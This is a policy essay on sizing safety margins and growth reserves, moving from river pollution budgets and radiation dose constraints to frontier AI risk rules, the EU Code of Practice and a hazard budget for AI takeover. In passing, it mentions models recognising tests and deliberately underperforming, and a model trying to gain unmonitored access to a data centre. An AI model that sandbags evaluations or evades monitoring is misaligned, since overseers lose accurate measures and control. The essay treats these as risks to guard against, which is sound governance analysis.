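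It is better to publish the margin and make it hard to draw on than to hide it. Hiding it may protect it for a while, because developers cannot ask for a margin they cannot see, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the margin is far too large, as at Goddard, or whether someone has already used part of it, as may have happened in the Chesapeake Bay.

A more serious objection is that regular revision could make a fixed margin unnecessary. If the state updates its plan every five years, it can correct a mistake in the next version instead of setting load aside in advance to cover it. Spacecraft projects do something similar. The Aerospace Corporation's *Mass Properties* tells reviewers to make sure that contractors support their growth allowances with an assessment of the design's maturity at each major milestone.

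Frequent revision justifies a smaller margin, but it can replace the margin entirely only if the state can detect an error before it does much harm and then reduce the load it has allowed. On a river, detection can take years because the limit matters most in dry summers, and several wet ones may come first, by which time the factory is operating. If the state needs five years to notice the error and another three to secure the necessary cuts, the margin has to protect the river for eight years, however often the state reviews the plan.

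### What the gap below the radiation limit is for

Radiation protection also leaves room below a total limit, but without labelling it as a growth reserve or an uncertainty margin. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends in its Publication 103 (2007) that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together, excluding natural background radiation and medical treatment. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of the likely harm to the body.

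Each source gets a lower figure, called a *dose constraint*, which its operator has to stay below when planning. *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment*, a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommends constraints of at least 0.1 mSv and less than 1 mSv a year. For waste disposal, the ICRP recommends no more than about 0.3 mSv. A waste site with a 0.3 mSv constraint leaves 0.7 mSv of the limit for something else.

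The IAEA intends the gap partly for other sources, including future ones. The constraint is meant to keep the total planned dose from all sources within the limit, and under the guide, regulators should consider "possible future practices" when they set it. They should assume that other installations on the same nuclear site will add to a person's dose, but they can ignore other local sources around a uranium mine in an extremely remote area. If the gap were mainly for errors in estimating doses, it would matter much less whether other sources were nearby.

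Uncertainty has a smaller role. The IAEA guide mentions it when discussing limits on the risk of accidents, whose probabilities are hard to estimate. The ICRP lowers a dose constraint because of uncertainty in one case, when long-lived radioactive material may build up in the environment. If planners cannot check whether the build-up would push doses above the constraint, or the check is too uncertain, the commission considers it prudent to limit the part of the dose from this material to about 0.1 mSv a year.

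The ICRP also justifies the constraint as a way to limit unfairness, which is a separate purpose from allowing for growth or error. Operators have to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, taking costs into account, but a plan that works well for the population as a whole could still expose a few people much more than the average.

The gap is therefore for other sources, future sources and, in some cases, uncertainty, but the regulator does not have to divide it among them. Suppose three sites are each predicted to expose the same person to 0.3 mSv a year. Together they use 0.9 mSv of the 1 mSv limit and leave 0.1 mSv. If the actual doses are 12 percent higher than predicted, the person receives about 1.01 mSv, just over the limit. A regulator could still approve a fourth source at 0.1 mSv because the predicted total would be exactly 1 mSv.

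In practice, the risk is smaller than this arithmetic suggests. The IAEA expects operators to bring doses below the constraint, and regulators calculate those doses for someone among the more highly exposed. If a source exceeds its constraint, an investigation should follow. These precautions act as a margin, but because it is implicit, nobody can read its size from the constraints.

### Rules for a budget with two accounts

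A state that keeps two accounts should give each a written purpose. It should specify which sources may use the growth reserve and whether the reserve covers growth that needs no permit. It should also list the errors the margin covers and the confidence the margin is supposed to provide. Both amounts should be in kilograms, because percentages can mislead when people calculate them from different bases. The invented spacecraft's 160 kg margin is 16 percent of its basic mass, as the Air Force would calculate it, but only 13.8 percent of its predicted mass, which is the base that Karpati and colleagues use. They also advise engineers to avoid the word "reserve", because people have used it for so many things. A state that keeps the word should always specify what the reserve is for.

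The state should also write down that a permit application justifies a draw on the growth reserve, and evidence of an error justifies a draw on the margin. It should record each draw only once. Spacecraft teams keep a list of mass "threats", each with an estimated size and probability. When one occurs, they add it to the basic mass and take it off the list. A state could keep a similar list of suspected omitted sources.

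Loans between the accounts should go only from the growth reserve to the uncertainty margin. The state can use an unclaimed part of the reserve to cover an error while it arranges cuts, because at worst it will have to delay or refuse an applicant. This gives the state some of the benefit of a single pool. It should not lend margin to a factory, because the factory is unlikely to give it back.

The office that issues permits can approve draws on the growth reserve, since it already chooses among applicants. A different body should approve draws on the margin. For spacecraft, ISO describes a control board that reviews margins and should have the authority to order lighter designs. ISO recommends including the programme office on the board, even though that office wants the mission to fly. This can work because the programme office will suffer if the spacecraft is too heavy to launch. A permitting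 office has less to lose if a river fails its standard in ten years, so an outside body should approve draws on the margin, as EPA does when it reviews a revised TMDL.

The two accounts need different rules for refilling. After the state draws on the margin, it should name the cuts that will restore it and set a date for them. The growth reserve needs no automatic refill, because new dischargers can look for offsets once it is empty. If a factory closes or existing sources cut more than the plan requires, the state may add the freed load to the growth reserve, as long as the margin is full.

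Finally, the public should be able to see what is left. Beech (2013), of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recommends that managers compare a spacecraft's estimated mass, the possible changes to it and the maturity of the estimates, preferably on a single sheet. A river's accounts could fit on one too. Suppose that a factory gets a permit for 6 kg, the state then discovers 5 kg from septic tanks, and farms later cut their load by 5 kg:

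| Event | Load assigned or found | Uncertainty margin | Growth reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adopted | 80 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| Factory gets a permit | 86 kg | 10 kg | 4 kg |
| Septic tanks discovered | 91 kg | 5 kg | 4 kg |
| Farms make further cuts | 86 kg | 10 kg | 4 kg |

Every row adds up to 100 kg. With a single pool, the third row would show 9 kg available, and a company asking for 8 kg would seem to have a good case. With two accounts, the company can see that only 4 kg is available to applicants and that the state still has to restore half of the margin.

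## Growth and uncertainty in current AI safety rules

The river's accounts add up to 100 kg in every row because the state began with an estimate of how much pollution the river could take. Rules for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, have no such starting figure. Companies and regulators mostly judge one model at a time, without an agreed total risk to divide among the models.

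Some other industries limit risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. AI companies usually rely on *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards or hold back a model. Ability is only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who uses the model and what they want to do with it.

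The thresholds also differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold of September 2025 depends on whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold of April 2025 depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

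Anterola and colleagues propose translating these thresholds into expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. Regulators could in principle add up these figures across models, but the paper instead uses them to set a minimum standard that every company's threshold would have to meet.

### What the European safety margin covers

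The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Developers can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they meet these duties, although doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the work on the code's safety and security chapter, dated July 2025.

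Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, a developer decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Tiers are required for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must then apply its criteria with a safety margin.

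The Code does not set the size of this margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. It must take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of three things: the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The word "changes" brings in growth, while the other two words describe what an uncertainty margin is for. The five tests used for the river sort the Code's own examples as follows:

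| Example in Measure 4.1 | What should cover it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities improve after the assessment | Growth reserve for expected improvements, uncertainty margin for unexpected ones |
| Tests fail to bring out what the model can do | Uncertainty margin |
| Similar assessments were inaccurate in the past | Corrected estimate for a consistent error, uncertainty margin for the rest |
| Someone circumvents or subverts a safeguard | Uncertainty margin |
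| Someone deactivates a safeguard | Uncertainty margin if an attacker does it, a new assessment if the developer does |

*Under-elicitation* is the failure of tests to bring out a model's abilities. Evaluators may give the model poor instructions or too few tools, or the model may recognise the test and underperform. In each case, the ability already existed when the evaluators made their estimate, like the septic tanks that the state missed.

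Developers can use similar past assessments to estimate both the average error and how much errors vary around it. If past tests underestimated models by about 5 points on average, the developer should add 5 points to its estimate, just as an estimate of river flow should include any expected loss. The margin should cover only the variation around that average.

Capability improvements are harder to classify as growth or uncertainty because they can have several causes. A developer may train the model further or connect it to new tools, and could postpone either step, much as a state can refuse a permit. Users may find better ways to instruct the model, which needs nobody's permission and is closer to a farmer ploughing more land. An apparent improvement may also be a capability the model already had but the original tests missed. A higher score six months after release does not by itself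 show which of these happened.

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code of Practice, if a developer's own change to a model materially undermines the case for its safety, the developer must complete a new assessment and update its report before putting the changed model on the market. A developer therefore should not treat the margin as advance permission for upgrades. But the margin still has to cover improvements the developer did not choose to make, at least until the developer notices them and responds.

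The margin can also cover growth in a model's use. An appendix to the Code lists the number of business users and end users among the possible sources of risk, and the margin must account for changes in those sources. A model that gains ten million users may become riskier even if its abilities stay the same. Similarly, a sewage plant discharges more as its town grows, but the plant's permit states a maximum, while the Code does not require a cap on users.

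### Growth in the number of models

The margin in Measure 4.1 does not address growth in the number of models and developers. The measure uses "overall systemic risk" to mean the combined risk from one model, not the total risk to society. Under the Code's definitions, this covers the model's different versions but not a competitor's model.

Suppose every developer leaves an adequate margin and each model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe that year is about 0.1 percent with ten models and about 0.5 percent with fifty. The total risk is five times as high, even though each model is as safe as before and no developer has used any of its margin.

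Radiation rules deal with this problem by setting a limit on the total dose that is higher than the constraint on each source. The Code has something like the constraint but no overall limit above it.

Under the Code, developers may study competing models when they gather information, and the list of risk sources includes interactions with other AI systems. A developer should therefore consider whether its model would become more dangerous when combined with a rival's, but it still assesses only its own model and does not add up the risk across the industry.

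Comparing a new model with existing ones can hide growth in total risk. In a *marginal risk* assessment, a developer asks how much risk its model adds to what is already available. If each release is allowed to be a little riskier than the last, the baseline can keep rising, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that absolute risk can then rise unnoticed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, raises the same concern, especially about models whose *weights*, the numbers that make them work, anyone can download. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot effectively recall downloaded copies.

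Under the Code of Practice, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to an earlier one if the developer foresees no materially different danger, the new model scores no higher on relevant tests (apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk), and nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. The earlier model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared.

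This comparison requires a second safety margin, for uncertainty such as measurement errors and missing information about the earlier model. Its wording does not refer to growth, so it is more clearly an uncertainty margin than the one in Measure 4.1. It can support the claim that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. But if both remain in wide use, their combined risk may exceed that of the old model alone.

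### The case for a single margin

There is a reasonable case for the Code's single margin. Measure 4.1 helps a developer decide whether one model is acceptable, and no other company is waiting for a share of that model's margin. The early spacecraft designs described above had a single power contingency for a similar reason. A developer also cares about the combined effect of poor tests and later improvements, because if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, which of the two was the cause matters little for the immediate decision.

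The single margin can still mislead people inside the company. Suppose that a risk tier begins at 100 points on some test and a model scores 84. The developer expects users to find methods that will add 8 points before the next assessment, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The error in the test itself has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, they combine to

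√(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 points

For 90 percent confidence, the developer needs 1.28 times this amount, or about 7.5 points, on top of the expected 8. The total is 15.5, and the model's gap is 16, so it passes.

A product team then proposes a new tool that would add 6 points. The developer already expects users to take up 8 of the 16 points of margin, so the tool would leave only 2 for error. The chance of reaching the tier would rise from about 9 percent to 37 percent. The Code would require a new assessment if the tool materially changed the model's capabilities, but if the safety report gives only a "margin of 16 points", the team might think the tool would leave 10.

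The two errors are also unlikely to be independent. If evaluators failed to find the best way to use a model, users have more left to discover after release, so a large test error may be followed by a large improvement. If the errors were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add up to 8 points, and the developer would need about 10.2 points for error instead of 7.5. The total would be 18.2, and the model would fail.

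A single margin for both growth and uncertainty is therefore defensible when judging one model, provided that the developer calculates the expected growth separately before adding it to the margin. If the drafters had wanted to divide risk among companies, they would have needed a different arrangement, because each company would have had a reason to claim any room that another did not seem to need.

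### What developers have to report

Under Measure 7.2 of the Code of Practice, a developer must explain in a report why the model's risks are acceptable and give "details of the safety margins". It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would stop being true. Measure 7.3 adds much of the information that someone would need to divide the margin into parts:

- the results of the relevant tests, and how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities
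- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
- the limitations of the safeguards
- how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ.

The first and third items mainly concern uncertainty, the last concerns growth, and the second can involve both. The Code does not explicitly require the developer to say how much of the margin is for uncertainty and how much is for growth. In the example, a report could give the score of 84, the tier at 100 and a general account of the planned upgrades, but omit the 8 points of expected growth. The six-month plan needs only a "high-level description", and it covers the developer's own work, not the methods that users may find.

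Developers may also describe risks with words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. This can be more honest when the evidence is thin, but it prevents anyone from subtracting an expected improvement and calculating what remains.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that receives these reports, is in the best position to separate growth from uncertainty in the margin. It gets the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, and can request further details about the tests and safeguards. But a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The interim report must include the margin and the reasons for proceeding, but need not include the six-month plan. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office may therefore see the margin without the main evidence about planned growth.

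Each developer also has to give the AI Office a longer-term forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it plays a similar role to a county's population forecast in a river plan. If the AI Office compared these forecasts across companies, it could see whether several developers expected to reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, but it would still have no total risk to judge the result against.

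The public sees much less, because developers publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. An outside researcher usually could not tell from the summary how much of a margin the developer expected to use. It would do much to fix this if the summary also gave the share of the margin set aside for changes expected before the next update. Updates are due at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions.

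### Margins and buffers in company policies

It is doubtful that developers leave the required margin at all. Ziosi and colleagues found, without giving a count, that developers "often fail to incorporate safety margins" when they apply their thresholds, even though regulatory documents call for them. A company could leave some room in practice without describing it, so the finding is stronger evidence about what outsiders can verify than about how cautious each company is.

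Ziosi and colleagues also found that company frameworks often leave out, or leave implicit, how to combine several risks into one decision. For instance, it is unclear whether a model should count as unacceptable if its cyber risk is too high but all its other risks are low. Ziosi and colleagues use "aggregate" risk to mean the sum of different dangers from one system. If companies have not settled how to add those up, they are even further from being able to calculate a total across many companies.

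Advice to developers sometimes merges growth and uncertainty too. Raman and colleagues recommended margins for errors in risk estimates and for safeguards that fail. They also wanted the margins to allow for AI becoming cheaper, more accessible and easier to use, so that thresholds would remain safe until the next revision. But costs fall fairly predictably, so the expected fall belongs in the developer's estimate, not the margin.

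Anthropic once tried to state a buffer in numbers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next capability level. The policy also mentioned a "6x scaling buffer". The name suggests room for models to grow while the company prepared the next safeguards.

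The company had trouble measuring this buffer. The policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that the company's tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold gap. The company could not predict the gap with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions, and judged the risk to be minimal. A growth reserve needs an uncertainty margin as well, because a company that does not know how far its model is from a threshold cannot know how much the model can grow before reaching it.

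A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in use in 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That phrase could cover expected growth, test error or both.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, now puts more weight on written arguments for safety. It separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that the overall risk depends on many developers and that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures regardless of what its competitors do. For AI systems that could automate research, it suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder safeguards may be sensible. These would give the company warning before the main threshold, but their value would depend on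 how quickly capabilities grew between the two.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". This is closer to a budget than separate judgements on each release would be, because a second model can raise the company's figure even if it is no more dangerous than the first. However, the figure excludes rivals' models and is not a share of an agreed total.

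### Buffers borrowed from banking

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes safeguards that would respond to growth across the whole AI industry. They are based on Basel III, the international banking standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under Basel III, banks hold more capital when their assets are riskier, and regulators can require an additional buffer when lending grows quickly across the economy.

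Mehta's "buffers" are not portions of a risk total. They are requirements such as more testing, independent audits, isolation from networks and limits on the speed of deployment. Three measurements determine how strict they should be. The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second measurement counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model fail, giving more weight to independent experts and those with better access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only send the model queries count as 200, while the same hours with full access to the model's internals count as 1,000. The third measures how consistently the model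 behaves safely under pressure.

The count of testing hours deals with uncertainty, since a model that few people have tested needs stricter controls. A separate "Capability Surge Index" would deal with growth by tracking how fast the combined ECAR of the most important AI companies was rising, along with results on dangerous-capability tests and other benchmarks. Regulators would tighten the controls during a surge and could relax them when progress slowed.

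This mechanism addresses the growth that Measure 4.1 of the European Code leaves out, but it does not create a growth reserve. A reserve sets room aside for newcomers, whereas Mehta's controls would slow everyone down when the industry grew too quickly. Poor testing and a surge may also trigger the same audits and deployment limits, so when the surge ends, a regulator could relax an audit requirement that a poorly tested model still needs. Recording the reason for each control would prevent this, and Mehta's separate measurements would make that possible.

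Another difficulty is that autonomy and reach are scored relative to the most advanced system at the time. A model with a C of 100, an A of 1 and an R of 0.5 has an ECAR of 50. If a rival then releases a model that is twice as autonomous, the first model's A falls to 0.5 and its ECAR to 25. Its required safeguards could become weaker even though it is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate for a system that follows the whole industry, and the rival's high score would still raise the combined figure. But a regulator who wanted to know whether total risk had doubled over two years would need a fixed scale.

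The proposal covers only models that companies use internally, and Mehta presents it as an untested, voluntary pilot. Mehta also acknowledges that auditors cannot check capability on a balance sheet, as they can a bank's capital, and that no central bank could step in after a failure. Because the proposal responds to the speed of growth, the surge index would fall if progress stopped, even at a high level of risk. Regulators could then relax the controls, just as a state might become less strict about a river already at its pollution limit once new factories stopped arriving.

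## A catastrophic AI risk budget with two reserves

A regulator would need a total before dividing AI risk the way a state divides phosphorus. The closest thing to one is in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop. The group wrote the post a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It calls its proposals tentative and says it spent most of a week on them.

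### A cap of roughly 1 percent a month

The post describes four ways to slow the most advanced AI work. The government could pause it, require companies to devote fixed shares of their computing power to customers and safety research, let them use only older models to automate AI research, or cap the existential risk that each company may run. The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best system in principle, but it would take the most preparation and could be hard to run competently.

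The group's example numbers for the cap cover the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this comes to an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

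The group calls this limit enormously high and compares it with American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. Even so, the group thinks companies might find it extremely hard to stay under 1 percent while AI is changing so quickly.

Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The target could also change. The United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones, or relax them if China sped up. This would change the limit itself, as a new water-quality standard would, so neither a growth reserve nor an uncertainty margin should be used to cover it.

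The post doesn't describe a reserve for a fourth company or a margin in case the assessors are wrong. It does warn that companies will press the assessors to find that their AI is not risky.

### What the monthly cap adds up to

The sums below are an illustration built on the group's numbers and are not part of its proposal. They assume that the period lasts 18 months and that each company's risk is independent of the others'. A *monthly hazard* of 1 percent is a 1 percent chance that a company causes a takeover in a given month, if none has happened before. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so the chance of at least one takeover is

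1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

This is close to the 40 percent target. More companies or worse estimates would raise it:

| Companies | True monthly hazard of each | Chance of a takeover in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1% | 42% |
| Four | 1% | 52% |
| Five | 1% | 60% |
| Three | 2% | 66% |

In the second and third rows, every company obeys the cap and the assessors are right, but the total still rises because the industry has grown. In the last row, no new companies have joined, but the assessors reported 1 percent when the true figure was 2 percent, which has the same effect on the total as adding three companies.

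The total also depends on the length of the period. The group's estimate of 18 months assumes development at full speed, but regulation is supposed to slow it down. If the period lasted 30 months, three companies each running a 1 percent risk per month would create a 60 percent chance of a takeover, the same as five companies over 18 months.

The AI Futures Project would set the maximum monthly hazard above the 1 percent average, because it expects the early months to be safer than the later ones. Suppose each company runs a hazard of 0.5 percent a month for a year and then 2 percent a month for six months. The average is 1 percent, but the cap has to be 2 percent. That cap would also let a company run at 2 percent from the first month, and if all three did so for all 18 months, the chance would again be 66 percent.

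Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how loose a monthly cap can be. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around the same example. It allows development to finish up to 12 months late, so it can take 30 months in all. The ceiling for the whole industry is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling throughout, the chance of a catastrophe would be

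1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) ≈ 77%

This is slightly worse than full speed without any ceiling. In practice, a company that kept to the ceiling could run much less risk, because the early models are far below it. One plan in the model leaves a chance of only 8 percent, but the ceiling alone does not guarantee that. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly.

A budget of that kind needs a unit that adds up. Probabilities do not, since two separate 60 percent chances cannot make 120 percent. Hazards do. A total hazard H over the whole period gives a probability P of catastrophe, where

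P = 1 − e^(−H), so H = −ln(1 − P)

For a 40 percent chance, H is about 0.51. Dividing this among 54 company-months allows each company a hazard of 0.95 percent a month, which the AI Futures Project rounds to 1 percent.

### One pool with two claims on it

Suppose that a cautious regulator holds back half of the 0.51 in a single pool, without recording what the pool is for. The three companies share the other half, about 0.255, which caps each of them near 0.47 percent a month. The pool is large enough to cover a twofold error in the assessments, because if the companies' true hazards are twice what the assessors report, the total reaches 0.51 and the chance of a takeover is the 40 percent that the budget allows.

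Two new companies then apply to develop frontier models. Each asks for the same cap as the others for the full 18 months, which takes 0.085 from the pool. The regulator can see 0.255 that nobody is using, so it agrees to both. The five companies now hold about 0.426, and the largest error that the budget can cover is

0.51 / 0.426 ≈ 1.2

The budget will now break if the true hazards are more than a fifth higher than the assessed ones. If they are twice as high, the chance of a takeover is 57 percent instead of 40, even though every company is within its cap and the regulator can truthfully report that a third of the pool remains.

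To cover a twofold error and leave room for two newcomers, the regulator has to divide the budget by two and then among five companies:

0.51 / (2 × 5 × 18) ≈ 0.28% a month

With separate accounts, the same budget is

0.51 = 0.153 (three companies) + 0.102 (growth reserve) + 0.255 (uncertainty margin)

When a newcomer arrives, 0.051 moves from the growth reserve to that company, and the margin stays at 0.255. The table compares the caps:

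| Monthly cap per company | Companies | Largest error covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | Three | None |
| 0.47% | Three | 2-fold |
| 0.47% | Four | 1.5-fold |
| 0.47% | Five | 1.2-fold |
| 0.28% | Three | 3.3-fold |
| 0.28% | Five | 2-fold |

The 3.3-fold protection in the fifth row is temporary, like the river's 0.5 percent, because it lasts only until the newcomers arrive.

These figures assume that both newcomers start in the first month, which is the worst case. If they start halfway through, they use half as much of the budget, and the 0.47 percent cap still covers a 1.5-fold error. A regulator could therefore set the growth reserve in company-months, based on when it expects newcomers to start.

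The uncertainty margin here must be larger than one sized for only three companies, because the estimate of each company's hazard may be wrong by some factor and each new company adds its own error. In the main river example, the uncertainty was about the river's capacity, so it stayed at the same number of kilograms however many factories discharged into it. To cover hazards twice as large as estimated, the margin for AI risk must be as large as everything the regulator will ever assign, including the growth reserve.

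Keeping both reserves lowers the cap from 0.95 to 0.28 percent, and companies may struggle to meet even the higher figure. If they cannot meet the lower one, the regulator has to reduce the planned number of companies, accept less protection against error or admit that the 40 percent target cannot be met. If the reserves are pooled, the regulator does not see this choice until the new companies have arrived.

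### How much error to allow for

The factor of two is arbitrary. No record exists of how far past assessments of takeover risk were from the truth, so nobody can calculate the margin from it. The cap depends heavily on the factor chosen:

| Error to cover | Cap for three companies, no newcomers | Cap with room for two newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 0.57% |
| 1.5-fold | 0.63% | 0.38% |
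| 2-fold | 0.47% | 0.28% |
| 5-fold | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 10-fold | 0.09% | 0.06% |

Published forecasts suggest that a factor of two may be too small. Gan points out that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, while surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophic outcomes. When converted to total hazard, the AI Futures Project's 75 percent is nearly 5 times as high as Samotsvety's estimate and 27 times as high as a 5 percent estimate. These estimates are answers to different questions, and assessors inside a company would know much more than an outside forecaster. But the assessors would have to disagree far less than these forecasters do for a factor of two to be cautious.

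As with the river, the regulator should correct for any error it expects before it sets the margin. If company pressure usually makes assessors underestimate risk by about 20 percent, the regulator should raise every estimate by a quarter before comparing it with the cap.

The main unknown in Gan's model is the productivity of safety research, meaning how much hazard a month of research removes. In the version fitted to the AI Futures Project's numbers, a month at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The regulator takes the lowest productivity that it cannot rule out and writes rules that would still work in that case, rather than choosing an error factor for the total.

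The most cautious plan in the model puts all of a company's computing power into safety research for a year. The company then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the capability research that once took half of it needs only an eighth, and safety research can use the rest. This plan meets both the ceiling and the deadline as long as productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. Below 57 percent, no plan can meet both, and between 57 and 69 percent it is unknown whether any plan can.

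The plan leaves the 8 percent chance of catastrophe mentioned above at 69 percent productivity, but only 2 percent at the fitted productivity. A forecast based on the fitted value would therefore seem to show room for another company. That room is the uncertainty margin, and the regulator would need evidence that safety research is as productive as the fitted value before allocating any of it. Customers would also have given up something for the margin, because in the model they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years under this plan.

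### Where the comparison with rivers breaks down

Some of the rules for a river's growth reserve and uncertainty margin, such as having an outside body approve any use of the margin, apply to AI with little change. But mistakes in a risk budget are harder to find and correct than mistakes in a pollution budget.

A river has a real capacity for phosphorus, even if the state can only estimate it. If the state knew that capacity was 100 kg, it could use the whole growth reserve without harming the water. The 0.51 in the AI example is a policy choice, and totals below it still carry a risk of catastrophe. With the 0.28 percent cap and perfect assessments, three companies create a 14 percent chance of a takeover, and five create a 23 percent chance. Leaving the growth reserve unused therefore reduces the risk, so a regulator needs a better reason to use it than a state needs to allow a new factory.

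Measurements can also show that a river is overloaded, although this may take several years, but a company's hazard can exceed its cap for a long time without any visible result. Suppose that three companies have the same hazard, and a regulator considers it equally likely to be 1 or 2 percent a month. After a full year without a takeover, the chance that it is 2 percent has fallen only from 50 to 41 percent. Near misses would be more informative. For example, if assessors caught a model trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre, they could raise their estimate of the company's hazard. They would still have to judge how much to raise it for a given number of near misses, with no long record to guide them.

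Because an AI takeover may be irreversible, the AI Futures Project says that assessments have to be forward-looking. A state that finds too much phosphorus in a river can order cuts and let the water recover. A regulator can likewise pause an AI company that exceeds its cap, but it cannot undo a failure that has already happened.

Risk taken in the first months still counts against the budget even if no takeover occurs. Suppose that three companies use the full 0.95 percent for nine months, which spends half of the 0.51, and no takeover occurs. The regulator might reason that the danger of those months has passed and announce a new 40 percent budget for the remaining nine. Measured from the start, the total hazard would then be about 0.77, and the chance of a takeover 54 percent. The survivors no longer face the past risk, but the public was promised a 40 percent limit for the whole period,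 and resetting the budget at every review removes that limit.

Growth is harder to define too, because existing companies keep building stronger models. In Gan's model, the hazard at full speed rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 a month at the beginning to 1.20 a month at the end, and three-quarters of the total falls in the last three months. Two newcomers, each as dangerous as one of the three existing companies, would raise the total by only two-thirds. Most of a realistic growth reserve might therefore have to go to the existing companies, which already have a share.

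The regulator could set each company's share for the whole period and let it use more of the share later. Under the 0.28 percent cap, each company gets a total of about 5.1 percentage points of hazard over 18 months. It might use 0.14 points a month in the first year and 0.57 a month after that. At the end of the first year, with two-thirds of the period gone, it would have used a third of its share. The company will need the rest for the models it expects to build, though a newcomer could easily point to it as unused room. Only a model that turned out more dangerous than expected should count against the uncertainty margin.

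Finally, the companies' risks are not independent, because they use similar methods and the same flaw could appear in several models at once. In this respect, the simple sums are too high. Three companies at 1 percent a month each have about a 17 percent chance of causing a takeover within 18 months. The chance that at least one does so is about 42 percent if the risks are independent, but only 17 percent if the same event would cause all three failures. If the risks partly overlap, the chance could be anywhere between those two figures.

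Shared errors work in the other direction. The same assessors would judge every company, so if they misunderstand how models fail, they will probably misjudge all the companies in the same way. Suppose that each company's hazard is uncertain by 0.2 percentage points a month, measured as a standard deviation. If the three errors are independent, the uncertainty in the total is

√(3 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.35 points

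If the errors are the same for all three, they add up to 0.6 points. Averaging several assessors' estimates does not help if they share the mistake. A regulator that treated the errors as independent would calculate a smaller margin, which would probably be too small.

Companies can also change one another's hazard. A newcomer may make the others hurry, or it may steal and copy their methods. The sums above don't include these effects, so a growth reserve sized only for the newcomer's own hazard may be too small.

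### Budgets for the parts of one system

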